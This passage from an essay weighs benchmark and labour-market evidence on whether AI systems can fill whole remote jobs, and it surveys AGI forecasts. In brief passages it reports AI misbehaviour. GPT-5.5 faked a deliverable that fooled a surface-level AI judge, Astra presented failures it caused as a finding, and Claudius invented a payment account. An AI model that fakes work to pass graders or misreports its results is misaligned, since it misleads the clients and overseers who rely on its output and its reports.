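If no AI succeeds at a project, the AI cost counts as infinite, so the human price is used. Suppose three projects cost $200 each when humans do them, and AI can do one of them for $20. The total cost falls from $600 to $420, so autoflation is 30%.

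This is generous to AI because it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. A client who didn't know which project AI could do might try it on all three, spend $60, and then pay for two freelancers. The total would be $460, a saving of 23%, not counting the time spent finding out that two of the attempts had failed. When AI fails five projects out of six, that time could easily be the largest cost.

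### Longer projects were no harder

The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure assumes that success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR, which introduced it, has used it mainly for software work.

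The assumption that models succeed less often on longer tasks fails on the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Fable 5's success rate stays at about 16% and never reaches 50%, so it has no 50% time horizon on this work.

The Center explains that the time a job takes a person depends on what is slow for people, which can differ from what is hard for AI. A professional can quickly transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving video game, but current models can't do either. Some digital art and programming tasks that can take a person hours take a model minutes. In a set of projects that mixes all of these, human completion time is a very poor predictor of which ones AI will complete.

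The shape of the line is uncertain. The freelancers reported their own hours, and 16% of the projects have no figure at all. Fable 5 had only 38 successes, which leaves a handful in each length group, so the slight rise could be chance. A steep fall like the one the time horizon depends on would probably still have been visible. Such a fall might still appear within a single kind of work, and the Center accepts that it does in programming.

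A long time horizon in software is weak evidence that an agent can do other remote jobs. An agent that handles eight-hour programming tasks may still fail on a file that takes an insurance analyst two hours.

### The judge that couldn't use the software

Paying people to inspect 240 deliverables for every new model is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge them. The agent opened both versions of a project in the proper programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier models, and the Center set the agent's threshold so that it accepted about the same share. The Center then had the agent judge work from two models it had not seen before.

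| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overrated Opus 4.8 more than twofold and GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help compare them, but it can't establish how much of their work is good enough.

The Center thinks the judge failed because it had the same weakness as the agents it was judging. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the file and rotate the 3D model, and current agents are bad at operating 3D software. Earlier AI models' mistakes were easy to see without this step, but newer ones produce work that looks right on the surface, which is the part this kind of judge checks.

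The critic presumably has the same problem, since it also had to open and check files, and it failed to stop GPT-5.5's fake picture. The problem could affect training too. Karpathy and Toner both argue that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, but here the automated judge was badly wrong. A developer who rewarded a model for high scores from this judge might end up training it to fake work, as with the bathroom, instead of doing it.

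Human judges may not stay reliable either. At launch they averaged only 11.4 minutes per comparison, because most of the AI's work had glaring faults and they were told to stop as soon as they found a fatal one. Subtler faults, such as a problem with a ring's prongs, take more attention to catch than an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to need longer, and to disagree more, as the work improves.

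### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI had reached 74% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work. OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, choosing ones in which people do much of their work on a computer. Professionals in each occupation then wrote 30 tasks, 1,320 in total. A task takes a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment firm prepares a quote. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm uses two field reports and some images to write a report on an insurance claim, which is similar to a claims analyst's work.

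Experts in the occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie. The usual score is the share of tasks on which the AI wins or ties. When OpenAI announced the test in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47% and GPT-5 had 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

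More recent results come from a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It uses only the 220 public tasks and has an AI model compare the systems with one another, so its scores don't show how often a professional would have done better. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60, which suggests the newest models differ in how much work they do as well as in the quality of the result.

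The same model can look nearly ready to replace people on GDPval but far from ready on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval at launch and 1.7% on the index. GPT-5.2 later scored 71% on GDPval at its highest setting, but its best result on the index was 2.5%.

The freelance projects take people about four times as long, but length is unlikely to explain the low scores, because in the July results the longer projects on the index were no harder for AI than the shorter ones. Brand and Burnham mention length as one reason for the low scores, but their review came out before those results.

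The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. Most of the freelance projects produce visual or audio work, where AI is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately widened this difference by leaving out content writing and related categories. AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little about progress. This is a sound way to build a test that stays useful for some years, but it means the automation rate underestimates how much freelance work AI can do. If the test had also included 60 writing projects and Fable 5 had completed 48 of them, its score would have been 29% instead of 15.8%.

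The grading may matter too, though probably less. A GDPval win means that an expert preferred the AI's report to one professional's, not that a client would have paid for either. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much the experts judged as customers and how much by appearance, and in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders found AI-assisted recommendations more coherent even when they were wrong. The score also doesn't show how bad the losses are. An insurer can accept an AI that loses a quarter of its comparisons because its reports are slightly dull, but if it loses them because it invented a figure, someone has to check every report.

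For an ordinary office job, GDPval is the more relevant of the two. A claims analyst never has to model an engagement ring, so Fable 5's 15.8% doesn't mean it fails at five-sixths of what an insurer needs. But GDPval becomes less reliable over time. About 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has passed, such as a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an AI with web access can look up what happened.

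### Messy files and the hardest tasks

AI systems' score on APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, was the middle one of the three tests. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and each takes an expert about two hours. An agent might have to work out whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal under European law. The documents it needs are in a file system that also contains duplicates, half-finished projects and another client's papers, so the agent has to find what matters, as a new employee would. An AI model grades the answer against a list of required facts.

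Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30% in February 2026. The writers had used AI to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be harder than normal law firm work. The harness may also have lowered the scores. It offers 79 tools, many of which just wrap ordinary programming tools that the models can probably use better. Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain programming harness would produce higher scores.

Agents' Last Exam is newer and divides professional tasks into three levels of difficulty. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex, and Fable 5 passed 22.0% in Claude Code, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the hardest level, most combinations of model and harness passed none. GPT-5.5 passed between 21% and 24% of the tasks in each of three harnesses.

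The order of the two models is more informative than their scores. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 here, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Which is the better remote worker depends on the work, so an employer can't tell from a single ranking.

GPT-5.5 also earned an average score of 42.8% on Agents' Last Exam, far above its pass rate, because it got parts of many tasks right without finishing them. This pattern was stronger in a test of the newest models at Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected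 every piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

In general, the systems did well when the task was clearly defined, as in programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. In one task, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while a human designer given the same task drew a simple one. In another, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone has to find such mistakes before fixing them, and Astra's would be easy to miss in a confident report.

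Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over tasks one by one as it reaches the full standard on each. This has already happened once, with basic charts. They removed these from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Leaving out charts, like leaving writing projects out of the Remote Labor Index, makes the published score lower than it would be for the whole job.

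### Work that doesn't fit in a brief

Other omissions make AI look better than it would in a real job. Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that any agent could attempt and any judge could grade on the spot, so they excluded work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to assess. Customer service, recruitment and most marketing are missing for similar reasons, as are open-ended roles in which a freelancer works for one client over a long period.

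These rules would exclude a claims analyst's job for several reasons. The analyst negotiates with policyholders, depends on colleagues, stays in the job for years, and may wait months to learn whether it was right to contest a claim. The index includes only projects whose briefs contain everything needed to complete them. At launch, the agents' instructions even included the sentence "Do not ask any questions," although a good new employee asks many during the first week.

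Brand and Burnham find the same limitation in all three tests they reviewed. In every task, the agent gets its instructions once, works, and hands in the result. The instructions don't change partway through, and no company policy or earlier decision outside the folder affects the work. APEX-Agents has an untidy file system, but its instructions are still complete. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores higher to be more useful in practice, but more as an assistant with separate tasks than as a replacement for the person who holds the job. If AI mastered all three tests, they think professionals would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

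Mazeika and colleagues admit that a system could complete every project on their index and still do worse than people at work the index leaves out. They are more optimistic about work that doesn't exist yet. A calculator replaced people who did sums but couldn't do the jobs they moved on to, whereas an AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained to fit the test, would probably have general abilities that carried over to new jobs. The condition about training matters because keeping 230 of the 240 projects private stops developers from training on those projects, but not from buying similar work, such as other floor plans, to train on.

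A low score on these tests is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. The projects on the index are tidier than most jobs, so a system that can't complete them can't replace the designers, animators and architects who did. But an agent could deliver the apartment plans perfectly without showing that it can handle a client who hates the bathroom and can't explain why.

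## Can AI systems fill whole jobs without changes to the employer?

An employee has to deal with difficult clients for months or years, and live with the results of earlier decisions. Few public trials have given an AI system a role like that, and the best known involved a very small shop.

### The shopkeeper Anthropic wouldn't hire

For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to stock a vending machine with popular products and make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack.

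Toner's examples of bad business, the neglected $100 offer and the metal cubes sold at a loss, come from this trial. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*, Claudius also invented an account with the payment service Venmo. On April 1 it insisted it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent the security staff many panicked messages. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought better models and a better set-up could fix most of the failures.

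Anthropic then tried both, as its *Project Vend* (2025) describes. The shopkeeper, Claudius, got newer models, customer records, a view of its stock and an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*, and the business expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to the copy of Anthropic's post in MarketNews' *Project Vend* (2026). The Decoder attributes the profits to better software and more bureaucracy, but adds that Claudius could still be manipulated and still made legal errors. Anthropic concluded, in MarketNews' summary, that such agents are close to running a business alone but still need a lot of human support.

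The shop is weak evidence that an AI can be a drop-in worker, because Anthropic kept changing the shop to suit the AI. Some changes, such as letting Claudius see the stock, shouldn't count against it, since any shop manager would expect the same. The extra layer of AI management is harder to excuse. Anthropic also changed the models and the set-up at the same time, without a clean break between the two phases, so we can't tell from the results how well the newer models would have done in the original shop.

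### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that AI could fill a more demanding role. The company said it now had an "automated research intern" (*Research acceleration*, 2026), meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use, made only modest use of AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Fewer researchers came to the office hours that teams held to help with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

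However, over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents must therefore have finished less than half of the successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all the tasks they tried. If they succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, for example, fewer than 30 of the 100 would have succeeded without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded. Research code is easier to check than a bathroom design, but the Center for AI Safety's experience with an AI judge is a reason for caution about the classifier's decisions.

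Human interns need plenty of help, so an AI system that needs help can still count as an intern. But "intern" is a low bar for a definition that concerns most remote jobs. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* compares the system to extra capacity for carrying out work around human researchers, which seems fair.

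In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on people at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. By August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. But human attention had become the limiting factor, because someone had to keep track of the results. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and some employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents.

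The gains also varied widely between jobs. At Anthropic, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, while invoices processed per accounts-payable employee rose only 1.4-fold, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The amount of useful software may not have risen as much as the number of code changes, and Anthropic had an interest in impressive figures as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Still, Anthropic continued to employ people to process invoices, even though it had unlimited access to Claude and strong reasons to automate the work.

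### What happened to freelance work

Freelance markets should show early signs of replacement, because a client who prefers AI can stop posting jobs. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published by OpenAI and Upwork on November 10, 2026, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do. It reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work, clients are combining skills in new ways, and AI-related projects have larger budgets.

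For the last finding, the researchers compared postings in the same month and subcategory of work, using data through April 2026. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related projects with a fixed price had budgets about 52% higher than other projects. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but their posted rates were only 1.5% higher. So clients were mostly buying more work, with little sign that they paid better for it.

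That is much less favorable than Upwork's earlier claim, in *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace*, that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour. The earlier figure measures earnings, while the other measures posted rates. AI-related work is also probably concentrated in fields that already pay well, such as software, and a comparison within each field removes that advantage.

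The budget figures can't show how much work AI has replaced, because they cover only the jobs that clients still posted. A shop owner who asks ChatGPT for a product description isn't counted. OpenAI and Upwork both gain if the public believes that AI creates work for freelancers, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns its money from freelance contracts. Upwork is also an OpenAI customer, and it recalled becoming an "OpenAI shop" in a customer story that Moomoo republished.

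Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA independently studied the same marketplace. Their data cover 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). They scored each category of work by how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. Translation scored highest, and photography was near the bottom. They then compared how high-scoring and low-scoring categories changed after ChatGPT's release.

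Demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%. Siddiq and Zhang focused more on whom clients hired. They turned each freelancer's profile into numbers that represent its meaning, then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the facts behind it, to measure how well different facts predicted demand. In exposed categories, self-presentation, credentials and reputation together became about 7.8% less important for predicting demand, while price became slightly more important. From mid-2025 to early 2026, cheaper freelancers won about 7.9% more contracts than expected from the earlier trend.

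One explanation, offered by UCLA Anderson Review, is that AI lets a less skilled freelancer do nearly as well as an expert. This fits the consulting experiment, where GPT-4 helped the weaker half of the consultants most. If this is right, AI was making human workers more interchangeable with one another, which is different from making them interchangeable with AI. A drop-in replacement for translators should eventually lower demand for them by far more than 7%.

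Some kinds of freelance work fell much further. A study of nearly two million postings in 61 countries found that demand for writing dropped about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes a study of 92,547 writers on Upwork that found a 2% drop in jobs and a 5.2% drop in monthly earnings in the first few months. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because new postings can fall faster than the work of established writers, who may have regular clients.

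Small jobs declined most. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, IT Business Net reports, while spending per active client reached a record. The median project on the Remote Labor Index costs $200, so a client can't judge from price alone whether AI can do a job. But a cheap contract is usually for a single task, and a client who needs only a blog post doesn't care whether the system that wrote it can also use 3D software.

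### Hiring in the wider economy

Employers have also advertised fewer permanent jobs in occupations that AI can affect. The International Monetary Fund studied 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies and found that demand for workers in these occupations fell by nearly 10% relative to others, according to The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles*. The comparison accounted for how far people could do the jobs remotely.

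The timing doesn't fit well with AI steadily getting closer to replacing workers. Demand had already fallen by about 10% when AI could do tasks that take a person an hour, and that gap didn't widen when AI became able to do tasks that take a day. The IMF points to growing demand for people who can use AI or connect it to a company's processes, which offset some of the losses. Most firms also hadn't adopted AI yet.

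IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the insurer Coface and a French employment observatory found that vacancies in France grew 12.4% less for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI. Jobs requiring more than four years' experience did no better than junior ones. Coface and the observatory don't claim to have shown that AI caused the slower growth.

The decline may have other causes. A Russian article, *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), describes a US working paper which found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT came out. AI may well have made the trend worse later, but the early start makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to ChatGPT.

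### Losing work without losing the job

Even if AI caused all of this decline, that wouldn't show that an AI system can do anyone's whole job. Suppose an insurer has ten claims analysts and gives AI the routine 60% of each analyst's work. Four analysts can now do the rest, so the insurer cuts six jobs, even though AI can't do the full job of any of the ten. Under the definition, AI has replaced a worker only if it takes on everything that worker was there to do, including the awkward cases and the responsibility for noticing them.

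Interviews with Anthropic's customers suggest that companies mostly use AI to replace parts of jobs. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews that Anthropic's economists held with people at 58 US companies that use Claude. Only two companies said that AI had eliminated a whole role and led to someone losing their job, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. About two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, while ten had hired more, mainly to install and support it.

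Nine of the companies had cut contractors. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) explains that companies had often outsourced this work already, so someone had written down exactly what it involved. One financial firm let go of well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. In these cases AI took the place of a remote worker, or came close, but only because the employer had reorganised the work years earlier to suit an outsider. Toner's colleague in university finance has a job that nobody has simplified in this way.

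Anthropic chose its sample of customers to be varied rather than representative, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* notes that the sample left out companies that had tried Claude and given up. TechRadar also gives much lower percentages for reduced hiring and for cuts to contractors, possibly because they are shares of a different total. The counts are better read as examples of what companies do with AI than as estimates for the economy.

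AI can also shift work from one employee to another. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (July 2026) reported that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages in its US sample concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's. A salesperson might use ChatGPT to examine customer data that would once have gone to an analyst. The company then needs less of the analyst's time, even though no AI system fills the analyst's job.

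Masters of Scale reports that Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, has said 23% of businesses that moved work to AI are already bringing people back. Upwork profits when they do, and the figure doesn't show how much of the work went back to people.

### Would a true drop-in worker spread quickly?

Aschenbrenner expected a sudden jump in AI's economic effect. He thought earlier systems would take so much tedious work to integrate that many companies would still be integrating them when a drop-in worker arrived. The drop-in worker would need little integration, so companies could start using it at once.

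The interviews support his view of integration. Qubit reports that building a good AI workflow took experts, some of whom resented being asked to automate their own jobs, and that newer models made much of the AI software companies bought out of date within months. A company that expects this might sensibly wait. But the jump itself can't be tested because no drop-in worker exists, and a company that has waited may also have nobody who knows how to supervise one.

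Patel went further in a December 2025 essay, arguing that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is missing abilities. He thought AI workers with human abilities would spread faster than human hires because they could read a company's whole message history in minutes and share what they learned with other copies. Companies regularly take on new people despite the risk of a bad hire, so if they aren't rushing to hire AI, the most likely reason is that it can't yet do the job.

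AI companies are the best place to test whether slow adoption explains why people still have jobs, since they need no persuading and can get their own models at cost. OpenAI's researchers adopted agents within months, which supports Patel's claim that useful AI spreads fast. Yet people at both OpenAI and Anthropic still had to steer the agents and check their work, so slow adoption can't be the main reason that people still work there. It could still be the main reason elsewhere, since old software or legal liability might slow an insurer down.

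Toner expects the winners to be companies that rebuild their processes around uneven AI before any drop-in worker exists. Anthropic's economists scored nearly 300 uses of AI by their reported value and by how much the company had to change. The most valuable uses nearly always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. This is the best support for Toner's view so far, but it comes from interviews with satisfied customers, and companies that were already well run may have been better at both reorganising and using AI.

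In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around many small motors, which took decades. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. The employees who monitor Anthropic's agents are an early example.

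The comparison with electricity is strongest for today's AI, which is more useful when employers reorganize work around it. A drop-in worker would by definition not require that change. An insurer could add it to an existing claims department, just as a factory owner could have hired one more weaver. To show that even this system would spread slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other reasons, such as regulation and justified caution where mistakes are dangerous. Those reasons are good ones for hospitals but much weaker for routine office work. OpenAI's researchers took up agents quickly, which suggests that a system that fitted into ordinary jobs could spread in years rather than decades.

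### The Turing Valley

In the meantime, workers' pay may depend on which of AI's abilities improve. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs use a mathematical model in which work requires several kinds of knowledge. Companies combine people and AI systems in hierarchies, where a person or AI system that can't solve a problem passes it on to another. Competition sets wages and the price of AI. Ide and Talamàs show that total labour income rises when AI improves at something it already does better than people, and falls when AI improves at something it does worse.

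In a simplified, invented example, half of an insurer's claims depend on the wording of the policy and the other half on dealing with people. AI settles 90% of the wording claims and 30% of the people claims, which is 60% of all claims. It passes the rest to an analyst, who can't help with the leftover wording claims but raises the share of people claims settled to 80%. Together they settle 85% of all claims.

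Each AI system handles one claim an hour, and the analyst can review four leftover claims an hour, so one analyst can support ten systems. The analyst raises the share of claims each system settles by 25 percentage points, which adds 2.5 settled claims an hour across the ten systems. If AI systems are plentiful, the insurer pays for each one what it could earn without an analyst, and the value of the extra claims goes to the analyst.

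| | Settled by AI alone | Settled with the analyst | Systems per analyst | Extra claims per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 85% | 10 | 2.5 |
| AI improves at wording, from 90% to 100% | 65% | 90% | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| AI improves with people, from 30% to 50% | 70% | 85% | 13.3 | 2.0 |

When AI gets better at wording, it sends the analyst fewer hopeless claims, so the analyst can support more systems and still contribute as much to each. If it instead gets better at dealing with people, it settles claims that the analyst would have settled anyway. The analyst can still support more systems, but contributes so much less to each that the analyst's total contribution falls.

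If AI catches up with the analyst at dealing with people, the analyst adds nothing by supporting it. The analyst can then handle claims directly and ask AI for help with the hard ones. As AI improves, so does its help, and the analyst's income starts to rise again. The valley in the title is this fall and rise in labour income, which occurs if AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually. Income may not return to its old level, because an analyst who handles one claim an hour can settle at most one, however good the help, and this analyst once added 2.5 an hour.

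The model concerns total labour income, so some workers can lose while the total rises. It also assumes that markets adjust, so it leaves out the months or years someone may spend looking for another job. Even so, meeting the remote-worker definition requires developers to fix the things AI does worse than people, and those are the improvements that lower labour income in the model.

Morris and colleagues similarly hypothesize, without testing it, that uneven systems mostly complement people while more even ones replace them. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. Companies moved employees to work that AI couldn't do, and few eliminated whole roles, but very uneven systems also replaced contractors and took over small freelance jobs. When someone's entire job is one task that AI does well, AI's weakness at other tasks doesn't protect that job. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible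 for jobs that combine many kinds of work than for jobs that consist of one.

### Claims that the bar has been met

Some people think AI has already met the drop-in worker standard. Miessler was nearly convinced by how easily a company can install Claude Tag, but a system that is easy to install may still need constant checking. Anthropic's employees work with Claude in their chats and calendars, and their attention limits the work it can do.

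Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told a reporter from The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI sells the model, but Brown knows what the tasks involve, and his colleagues' heavy use of agents makes his preference believable. That doesn't mean GPT-5.6 could replace the intern, since a manager may still need a person for the remaining tasks.

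OpenAI would gain more than almost anyone by announcing that it had met Aschenbrenner's narrower standard, a fully automated AI researcher. But its published target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and even that system would work under human supervision.

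## How does the definition change forecasts of AGI?

OpenAI's target of March 2028 applies to one occupation at one company. Other forecasts of AGI, or something close to it, range from 2027 to 2116. These dates refer to very different events, though people often compare them as if they referred to the same one.

### What each forecast is about

One of the most precise definitions comes from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The comparison is with how people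 performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better at using AI.

In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because medians from a group don't combine exactly. The panelists are also predicting a vote, which could come well after the system exists. Questions about what other people will conclude can be framed incorrectly. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after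 a critic pointed out an error in how it had framed one.

The institute's bar is much higher than Altman's median-human standard, but in one respect it is lower than an employer's. A system could fail at one task in ten in every occupation and still count as AGI. If those tasks are necessary, it couldn't fill any job by itself. The survey's footnote describes the event differently, as AI exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

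The forecasting site Metaculus has two AGI questions with long written criteria, and neither mentions a job. An older wording of the easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to pass a fairly lenient Turing test, score 90% on a set of language puzzles, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

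The harder question is about the first "general" system. The criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify the machine, scoring 90% on a large set of exam questions, and assembling a detailed model Ferrari with a suitable robot body. A system could do every remote job in the country and still fail this test because it can't assemble the car. Passing the tests for both questions also wouldn't guarantee that a system could hold down an office job for a week.

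In October 2026, the medians on Metaculus were September 3, 2027 for the easier question (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*) and November 8, 2030 for the harder one. Over the previous year, the easier question's median had moved only six weeks earlier, from October 17, 2027, while the harder question's had moved more than two and a half years earlier, from June 2033. The range shown for the easier question started on September 23, 2026, a date already past. That is possible because the question's answer is the date when someone first describes the system in public, and the judges can decide later that it qualified.

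The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over work inside AI companies. Its "automated coder" milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. A company with that system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

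Both milestones compare AI alone with people alone, so they are easier to reach than they sound. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, AI could produce 110 without them, and the two together could produce 200. The AI would count as an automated coder, because the company would give up its engineers before it gave up the AI. But the company should still keep the engineers, because without them output would fall from 200 units to 110.

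In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to forecast two events. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include physical work, and both require only that automation be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

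Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is the closest of these definitions to the drop-in worker. Astral Codex Ten gives AI that meets this definition a 25% chance of arriving by 2027.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on 90% of tasks | 2050 (median) | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) |
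| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) | The same |
| "Weakly general" AI, October 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, language puzzles, school mathematics and a video game | September 2027 (median) | None |
| "First general" AI, October 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test, exam questions and a robotics test, among others | November 2030 (median) | None |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | AI company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear on deliberate slowdowns |
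| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | AI researchers alone preferable to the best human researchers alone | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| High-level machine intelligence, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (50% chance) | No major disruption to science |
| Full automation of labor, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (50% chance) | The same |
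| Alexander's AGI | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance by 2027 | None |

### Is the disagreement about words or about progress?

The forecasts in the table differ partly because the definitions differ and partly because the forecasters disagree with each other. Comparing the same people's forecasts for different events helps show how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

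The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Largely the same people put AGI around 2050, about twenty years later. The forecasts are consistent because someone can expect AI to do a day's programming soon but take much longer to beat the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation.

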